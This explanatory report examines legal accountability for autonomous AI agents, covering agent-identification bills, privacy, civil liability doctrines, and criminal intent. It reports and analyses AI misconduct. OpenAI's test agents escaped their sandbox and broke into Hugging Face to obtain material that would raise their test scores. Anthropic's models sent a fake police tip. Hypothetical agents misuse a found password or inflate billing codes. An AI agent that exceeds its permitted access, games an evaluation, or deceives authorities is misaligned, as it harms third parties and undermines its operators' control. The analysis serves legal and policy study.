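The survey measured what executives want, which is a poor guide to what their companies can do. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, asserts that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, but gives no figure. A company could measure its own ability fairly easily by picking 50 actions that agents took last month and counting how many its staff can trace to an instruction and a responsible person within a day. An outside auditor should choose the actions, including some from the records of other companies' systems, because the company's own log will lack any actions it failed to record.

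### A bill on identifying agents

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that use agents. These would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor their behaviour, and revoke their access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that they should also cover tamper-proof logs, and that NIST would have a year to write the standards.

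The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contractors to meet them and would add them to federal agencies' security programmes. That could have a wide effect, because software companies often sell the same product to the government and to other customers. A common format for identifying agents would also be more useful to the shop's supplier than ten incompatible ones.

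The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two internet-naming companies, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox, which has a commercial interest in the domain name system, praised the prospect of building on it. The idea could still be sound, since Web Bot Auth also ties agents' keys to web addresses.

An inventory is most useful for finding agents employees have set up without telling anyone. It helps less against an intruder like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, in the incident Gottheimer cites, because an attacking agent won't register itself. The company would have to detect it by its behaviour. The bill's monitoring standards might help with that, but its identity standards would mainly make legitimate agents easier to recognise.

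Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. If this one doesn't pass before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Tracing agents also traces people

An agent's activity reveals a lot about its user. A personal assistant's log might include medical appointments, job applications and messages to a lawyer, together with the instructions behind them. If the agent uses the same identifier on every website, those sites can combine their records to reconstruct much of the user's life. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues warned that agent identifiers and activity logs could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the organisations that hold the data.

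In Europe, a log that can be linked to a person is personal data under the GDPR. Organisations may collect only what they need and keep it only as long as necessary, and they must sometimes delete it on request. These duties are in tension with investigators' need for detailed records, and with the EU AI Act, which will require automatic logs for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. Deletion is also a problem for logs that link their entries in a chain of hashes, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Engineers can mostly avoid this by keeping the personal details in a separate file and putting only a hash of those details, combined with a random number, in the chain. If they later delete both the file and the random number, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can recover the details from it.

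One compromise is for agent identifiers to work like number plates, which anyone can read but a passer-by can't normally use to look up the owner's name. An agent could show each website a different identifier, and a registry could reveal the user's identity only to someone with a legal right to know it, such as a defrauded supplier with a court order. The registry would hold a very sensitive list, so it would have to resist both hackers and officials who ask for too much.

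The need for tracing also depends on what the agent does. A supplier that ships £2,000 of goods on credit has good reason to want a way to find the buyer. It has much less reason to identify everyone whose agent looks at its catalogue. The shop owner, for her part, may not want the wholesalers she didn't buy from to know that her shelves are empty.

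## Who pays for harm when no person chose the act?

Good records can show that the shop's agent acted, but they don't determine who pays for what it did. So far the overnight losses have fallen on the shop owner, who at least chose to use an agent, but an agent can also hurt someone who never dealt with her.

Suppose the 400 units are boxes of snack bars, and the agent adds them to the shop's website after ordering them. The supplier's catalogue doesn't mention allergens, so the agent copies "no nuts" from a similar product. No person writes or approves the listing. A customer buys a box and leaves it open in her office kitchen. A colleague with a nut allergy checks the shop's page but not the box, which correctly lists almonds. She eats a bar and spends two nights in hospital.

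Food law has labelling duties of its own, but the colleague's compensation would mostly depend on general civil law. She could try four routes:

| Route | Whom she sues | What she has to prove | Human that the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The owner or the developer | A lack of reasonable care caused foreseeable harm | Someone who could have seen the danger |
| Employer's liability | The shop | An employee did wrong at work | The employee |
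| Agency | The shop | A legal agent with authority misled her | A legal agent who agreed to act for the shop |
| Product liability | The developer | A defect in the product injured her | None |

### What a careful owner would have done

A person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care and so causes a kind of harm she should have foreseen. To decide what was reasonable, courts look at industry standards, research and official guidance, according to *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

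Nobody saw the words "no nuts" before the page went live, so the colleague has to rely on the owner's earlier choice to let an agent publish allergen information unchecked. That may well be enough, because a court asks whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact events. Anyone who sells food should know that wrong allergen information can hurt people.

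In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous allergen mistake in one in 10,000 listings, and each does £20,000 of harm. The expected harm is £2 per listing. If a quick look at the box costs the owner 30p of her time and catches four mistakes in five, it prevents £1.60 of harm, so skipping it is negligent. A second check by a food specialist might cost £1 and could prevent at most the remaining 40p of harm, so she can reasonably skip it.

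Liability for more unusual harms is harder to settle. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that an agent can produce outcomes its developers or deployers can't fully anticipate. By October 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the shop's agent falsely reported a supplier to the police, the supplier would struggle to show that a shop owner should have expected it. A developer would have less excuse for not expecting it, because following such incidents is part of its job.

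The injured person normally has to prove a lack of care, and may face two defendants who blame each other. *Interface* discusses whether the user should have written a better instruction or the developer should have built an agent that copes with vague ones. An instruction such as "Keep the shop stocked" could support either argument.

### No employee to blame

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a shop assistant had carelessly typed "no nuts", the colleague could claim against the shop without having to show that the owner had trained or supervised the assistant badly.

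Under the traditional rule, this route fails when an AI agent replaces the assistant, because the agent isn't an employee and has no legal duties to breach. The owner might still be liable for her own negligence, but not if she took every sensible precaution. A business could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software that makes the same mistakes. Schneier (2026) objects to this incentive in *AI and Liability*, asking why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also excused the company's errors. He would treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it.

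Courts could mostly settle who pays by asking whether the shop would have been liable if a human assistant had done the same thing. This test is easy to apply to the snack bars, because a careful assistant doesn't guess about allergens. It is harder to apply to mistakes that people don't make, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page's code, because there is no standard of care for them.

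### The company's own words

Agency law holds principals responsible for what their legal agents do with authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this authority can be apparent, meaning that the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. An AI agent can't consent to act for the shop, so agency law doesn't strictly apply. But apparent authority depends on what outsiders saw, and the colleague saw a page with the shop's name on it. A court could also treat the page as the shop's own statement, without relying on agency law.

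A Canadian tribunal took this approach in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. According to Schneier, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

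In June 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users could check the facts themselves. The ruling was a temporary injunction, as The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* reports, and Google could still appeal when DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) appeared. Damages normally require fault under German law, but courts can prohibit a false statement without finding fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless.

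These decisions would help the colleague, since the shop published the listing on its own site. They would help less if an agent deleted someone's database, because both concerned statements that a company published under its own name. Neither case required dividing the blame between a developer and a deployer. Schneier mentions a pending lawsuit in Ontario by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's summary falsely identified as a sex offender. That case also concerns a statement, though it may show whether a false summary leads to damages.

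### A defect instead of a choice

Product liability doesn't require anyone to have chosen or noticed the harmful act. In the United States, a manufacturer generally pays if its product had a defect when it was sold and that defect injured someone. The rule can therefore still apply when an AI agent acts unattended. The difficulties are deciding whether software is a product and what counts as a defect in it.

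American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service (Gervais and Nay, *The Phantom Agent*), but some have begun to treat AI systems as products. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided whether the chatbot was defective. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill, arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy.

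One wrong listing doesn't prove a defect, because no AI model is right every time. The colleague could argue that the developer should have designed the agent to leave the allergen field blank when the supplier gives no data, which would have cost almost nothing. Her case is weaker if the agent has that rule and breaks it once in 10,000 listings. She might then compare the mistake to a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, but the comparison is strained because the agent runs the same software as all the others. The AI LEAD Act wouldn't help her here, because, as the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out, the bill covers negligent design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects but has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

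UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a system that keeps changing after release doesn't have one fixed design for a court to examine. The colleague would therefore need evidence of how the agent worked on the night it wrote the listing.

### California bars one defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie points out that the statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

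If the shop were in California, the owner couldn't defeat the claim by showing that her agent had written the listing on its own. She could still make the following arguments:

- **Causation:** The colleague would have eaten the bar anyway. Her browsing history might show, for example, that she opened the shop's page only afterwards.
- **Foreseeability:** A shop owner had no reason to expect the agent to invent allergen information, perhaps because the developer had told customers that it never would.
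- **Comparative fault:** Others share the blame. The colleague could have read the box, and the developer could have designed the agent better. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to the colleague, she would recover $80 of every $100 she lost.

AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but much of that defence could return as an argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, perhaps supported by the same evidence. The statute also creates no new ground for liability, so the colleague still has to prove negligence or a defect. It does prevent a developer and a deployer from both escaping liability by blaming the software.

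Congress might override AB 316. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft combines a federal duty of care for AI companies with a provision that would displace state AI laws. The provision's wording would determine whether it covers AB 316, which is a rule about defences in ordinary lawsuits.

### Europe's new rules for software

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products put on the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

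The colleague could sue the agent's developer as its manufacturer. She would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the colleague has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the developer fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the developer must then disprove it. This would help a great deal when nobody can fully reconstruct an agent's behaviour.

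Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. It doesn't cover property used only for work. The shop owner therefore couldn't recover the cost of her 360 surplus boxes under it. In most EU countries, a developer can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive doesn't treat information as a product, either. A reader was injured after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that the words "no nuts" are likewise only information. The colleague could answer that the defect was in the software that filled in the field. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to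 apply the new directive to such a case.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including those against deployers such as the shop. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so that October. The colleague will therefore have common European rules to help her against the developer, but her claim against the shop will depend on national law, so the outcome might differ between countries.

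### Is an objective standard enough?

Ayres and Balkin think courts don't need to find intention in the software if they judge the people behind it by objective standards. In American libel law, for example, a public figure who sues has to prove "actual malice", roughly that the defendant knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Nobody can show this about a language model, so the rule could protect any falsehood it produces. Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product instead of a reckless journalist. Courts would then ask whether the companies behind it had taken reasonable steps, such as installing filters.

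Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended only on a person's state of mind, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. In a 1954 American case, a man had to sell his farm even though he said he had signed the contract as a joke. Gervais and Nay conclude that agency law, vicarious liability and the rules on electronic contracts can already connect an AI agent's conduct to identifiable people, though they accept that some doctrines need modification.

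Both proposals identify whose conduct a court should judge, but the court may find that everyone behaved reasonably. Stanciuc quotes the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law".

The snack listings show how this can happen without any crime. After the owner's 30p check, one listing in 50,000 still contains a dangerous mistake. If the developer's customers publish a million listings a year and check them all this way, 20 people are injured, with total harm of £400,000. Under a negligence rule, those 20 people bear the whole cost. If careless human assistants had made the same mistakes, their employers would have to pay. Ayres and Balkin include strict liability among their objective standards, so this objection applies only to the standards based on reasonable care.

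### Paying despite reasonable care

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. As a third party, the colleague might benefit.

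Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe, because nobody will be able to collect damages after a large enough disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover an allergic reaction.

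Desai argues in *Strict liability* that the rule would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI. Economists also have an argument for it. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability give a company the same reason to take worthwhile precautions, provided courts set the standard of care correctly. But strict liability also makes the company pay for the harm that remains. The developer would have to cover the last 40p per listing, and would probably add it to its price. Customers who didn't think an automated listing was worth the extra 40p would stop using the agent for listings. Courts also wouldn't have to work out what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

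A serious weakness of putting strict liability on developers is that they don't control how people use their agents. The shop owner knows she sells food and can look at the box. If the developer pays whatever happens, she has less reason to spend 30p on checking. Letting the developer recover part of the cost from a careless deployer could fix this, but then courts would have to judge reasonable care after all. Other critics focus on misuse and the number of lawsuits. The Fulcrum summarises federal policy proposals under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability.

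Critics also fear that strict liability would make useful agents too expensive. The objection is weaker where an agent replaces an employee, because the employer was already paying for the employee's careless mistakes. It is stronger where an agent does something nobody would have paid a person to do, such as checking a small charity's accounts every night.

Legislators could also offer companies protection from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices, an approach described in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025). This might prevent some accidents, but someone injured by an audited agent could be left without compensation.

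The Trump administration favours liability over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful developers have to be. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill is closer to a negligence standard than Trahan's draft is, and its criminal provisions raise separate questions about intent.

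### Should liability move to developers as agents become more autonomous?

Interface proposes shifting liability from users to developers as users lose control, an idea it borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles. Its scale has five levels of autonomy, based on what an agent can do, who decides when and how it acts, and what it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable. Responsibility starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent works with minimal human involvement. Interface suggests strict liability might suit level 5. The shop's agent would probably be at level 4 or 5, since it chooses its own suppliers on the open web.

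Interface argues that neither side should escape liability completely, because users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected someone else to pay. Pearson (2026) would go further and shield end users from all negligence claims, because AI models are complex and unpredictable. That is reasonable for someone who could not have prevented the harm, but the shop owner could have, and a complete shield would remove her legal reason to check the box.

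An agent's autonomy depends partly on its owner, who can switch off the approval prompts. If liability depended on this setting, she could shift some of it to the developer by turning them off. The developer would have the opposite incentive, to add prompts so that the agent counted as less autonomous. Interface regards this as an advantage because it expects such controls to reduce costly mistakes. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A prompt that people click through might shift the cost to the user without preventing much harm.

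Each party's share of the damages would be better based on the precautions it controlled. The owner decides what the agent may publish and whether anyone checks it. The developer decides what the agent does when a supplier leaves out safety information. A court can examine these decisions without assigning the agent a level of autonomy.

Contracts can override any such division of liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers routinely use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. A shop owner who accepts the developer's standard terms might bear a loss that a court would otherwise have assigned to the developer. In the EU, the revised directive at least prevents developers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

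Interface also suggests insurance that pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. It would cover the colleague's hospital costs while the insurers of the shop and the developer argued over who should have noticed the almonds.

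## Can a crime that requires intent be charged when an agent acted alone?

An insurer's payment could settle the colleague's claim, but some acts lead to punishment as well as compensation. Suppose the shop's agent is comparing wholesale prices on another night and finds a rival shop's password in a file left online. It uses the password to log in to the rival's account with a supplier and copies the prices. If the owner had done this herself, she would probably have committed a crime. But she was asleep, and she had only told the agent to keep the shop stocked.

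Slabe (2026) writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that damages "only move money between two parties". A conviction also condemns the conduct publicly, and it can let a court order a company to withdraw an AI model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

### An act and a guilty mind

Most crimes have two parts: a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Prosecutors have to prove both, but the mental part varies between offences:

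| Mental element | What prosecutors must prove about the defendant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She meant to do it | Entering a computer without authorisation, under US hacking law |
| Knowledge | She knew the relevant facts | Health care fraud in the US, which also requires wilfulness |
| Recklessness | She saw a serious risk and took it anyway | Causing damage after such an entry, under US hacking law |
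| Negligence | She should have seen the risk | Workplace manslaughter in parts of Australia |
| None (strict liability) | Only that she did the act | Speeding |

An AI agent can easily carry out the act that a crime requires. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) discusses legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's suggestion that the law might hold a self-driving program liable for speeding, since that offence has no mental element. But only legal persons can face charges, and Mukherjee and Chang point out in *Operational Agency* (2026) that current law treats AI as property. To charge a crime that requires intent, prosecutors therefore need a person or a company with a guilty mind.

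A crime that requires intent can be charged if somebody told the AI agent to commit it. A thief who sends a small child into a shop to steal is guilty of the theft, and the law calls the child an "innocent agent". The same doctrine can apply to software. It doesn't apply when a shop's AI agent copies prices that nobody told it to get.

### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the intent of a person who works there. In the United States, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. English law is narrower. Courts traditionally looked for someone who was the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase that *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) traces to the House of Lords. Recent changes have widened the rule to cover senior managers acting within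 their authority.

Slabe points out that both routes require a human with a guilty mind. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager.

An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gives the example of a struggling hospital whose agent sends bills to the government. The hospital has told it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts choosing billing codes that inflate the payments. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knew. At worst, some employees were negligent. If one of them later noticed the false codes and let the billing continue, prosecutors could base a case on that employee's intent.

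Prosecutors may charge a person who was close to the accident instead of the company, but an unattended agent has no one supervising it as a safety driver would. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

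OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards but intended the agents to stay inside an isolated environment. The agents took material that could help them score well on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya.

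The attack involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a later investigation found about 700 agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts.

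Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Combs (2026) reported in July, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. Hugging Face did not sue and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. OpenAI retired one of the models involved and in August published a review in which it called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic checked its own tests and disclosed three earlier intrusions into other organisations' systems, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

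Officials have mostly used powers outside criminal law:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported.
- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
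- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter of 9 September, which Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) covered.
- In October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, Stanciuc reports.

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Recklessness is also a legal term, but proving it may not be enough for a conviction.

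### Who "intentionally" entered the computer?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Amazon used against Perplexity, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Another of its offences applies to someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage".

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, the conduct would probably fall under the Act. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so whose access it was is less in doubt than in Amazon's case. But the Act requires a person to act "intentionally", and OpenAI's staff meant to run a test and, by the company's account, did not mean to enter Hugging Face's systems.

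Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless, because it ran very capable models on hacking tasks with safeguards off and some connection to the outside. But in the offence they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

The precedents they cite have the same limit, because both defendants intended the access but not the harm, while OpenAI apparently intended neither. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student, Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had meant the program to enter other people's machines but not to cause damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a carmaker had deliberately sent customers' cars a software update that caused unintended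 damage.

British law has a similar problem. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act may not cover somebody who negligently or recklessly releases a system that then breaks into computers.

The law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations in Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), according to how far a person directed the agent. Applied to the shop owner, they look like this:

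| What the owner told the agent | Her likely position |
|---|---|
| "Log in to my rival's account and get the prices" | Guilty, because she intended the access and the agent was her instrument |
| "Find out what my rival pays, and don't tell me how" | Uncertain, and dependent on what she expected |
| "Keep the shop stocked" | Probably not guilty |

The second instruction raises the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact she deliberately avoided confirming. It is untested whether that would satisfy a statute requiring intentional access when an AI agent gained the access. Her position under the third instruction would be worse if the agent had broken into accounts before and she had ignored the warnings. As of late July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

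The federal government's main enforcement instruction deals with the first situation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. Such people already have the intent that the law requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the order and the July incidents may expose companies to new liability, but an executive order can only change prosecutors' priorities and can't remove an intent requirement from a statute.

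The third instruction illustrates Gabriel Weil's concern that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. Johnson (2026) likewise reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not offer a clear answer.

It isn't always a fault in the law when an agent causes harm and nobody can be convicted. Criminal law is designed to leave most accidents unpunished, and jailing an owner who took sensible care would achieve little. The lack of a culprit is more troubling when somebody took an obvious risk that no offence covers.

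### Punishing carelessness

Legislators could lower the mental element of some crimes to negligence or remove it, as the Mondaq article suggests. American law already does this under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which means an executive can be guilty of a minor food or drug offence without having committed it or known of it. But the article notes that due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people without some personal blame, so this approach suits fines better than long sentences.

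Slabe would create a new offence aimed at the company. It borrows from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which a 2023 Act created for large organisations. Prosecutors would have to prove two elements:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The prosecution would not need to show what any employee intended or what happened inside the model. Slabe's version goes further than the British offence, which still requires a person associated with the company to have committed fraud, because it requires no underlying crime.

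In the OpenAI case, the connection between the agents and the company would be easy to prove, and the trial would be about the company's safeguards. Slabe places the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. The drawback is that a court could convict a company without being sure it had been careless. Slabe accepts that this is essentially a negligence offence with the burden reversed, and rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful laboratories as well as careless ones.

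If the threshold were high enough to exclude trivial accidents, it might also exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, whose damage was contained. The offence also wouldn't cover the shop owner, who deployed an agent that somebody else had developed. That seems right for a small business, but the offence wouldn't cover a large bank that carelessly deployed an agent bought from a supplier either.

### Finding intent in the agent's behaviour

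Another approach keeps the existing crimes and changes how courts look for a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would have criminal law treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, much like an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from it. This would attribute the act to the company but not the intent, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, and a single intrusion, however serious, might not be enough.

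Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to examine the agent and trace its behaviour back to people. They call it operational agency, and it uses three observable characteristics as proxies for legal concepts:

| Characteristic of the system | Legal concept it stands in for | Question about the copied prices |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Did the agent log in to get the prices, or by mistake? |
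| Predictive processing | Foresight | Did its plan take account of the account belonging to someone else? |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Had the developer built in a check on using other people's passwords? |

A court would then draw a graph of the causal links between the developer, the deployer, the user and any AI systems involved, and use it to apportion blame. The agent itself would gain no rights or duties. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A court could learn very little about who was at fault from the user's lawful request alone.

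This would help a court decide what the developer should have done, but it would help less with a crime of intent, because evidence that an agent pursued a goal doesn't show that any person shared it. From the logs of OpenAI's test, a court might learn beyond doubt that the agents were seeking the answers on Hugging Face's servers, and still learn nothing about what OpenAI's staff wanted. A court that treated the agent's goal as the company's intent would be making a new rule of attribution, much like Diamantis's.

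The safety proxy is more promising because prosecutors could use it to show that a company knew of a danger and left out an obvious protection, which is evidence of recklessness. But the CFAA has no offence of recklessly letting an agent gain access. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies cover tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and none is a hacking prosecution.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

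The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It grew out of the same concern that dominated a Senate hearing on 30 September. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

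*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, outlines the bill. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute both developers and operators. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

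For developers, this would fill much of the gap. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring that ability, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Most capable models now have some hacking ability, so the same question would decide nearly every case. Companies would need standards for testing and containment to know what counts as reasonable.

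Operators' liability is less clear. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", while 葉 summarizes it as requiring them to know what the agent will do. If knowledge is required, a company that never asked whether its agent could hack might escape liability. The shop owner would probably not be liable under either version unless she had reason to expect a break-in.

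The bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's false billing. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to. Its prospects are also uncertain, because Hawley's demand for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

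### Agents that refuse to break the law

Since the threat of punishment doesn't deter an agent, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build obedience to the law into the agent. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want agents to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal law, and to refuse illegal orders from their users. The law would place duties directly on these agents without necessarily giving them rights.

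Such an agent would have left the rival's account alone while the owner slept. It would also help in the easier case, where the owner tells it to log in, because it would refuse. Earlier proposals for law-abiding software relied on programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read the statutes themselves.

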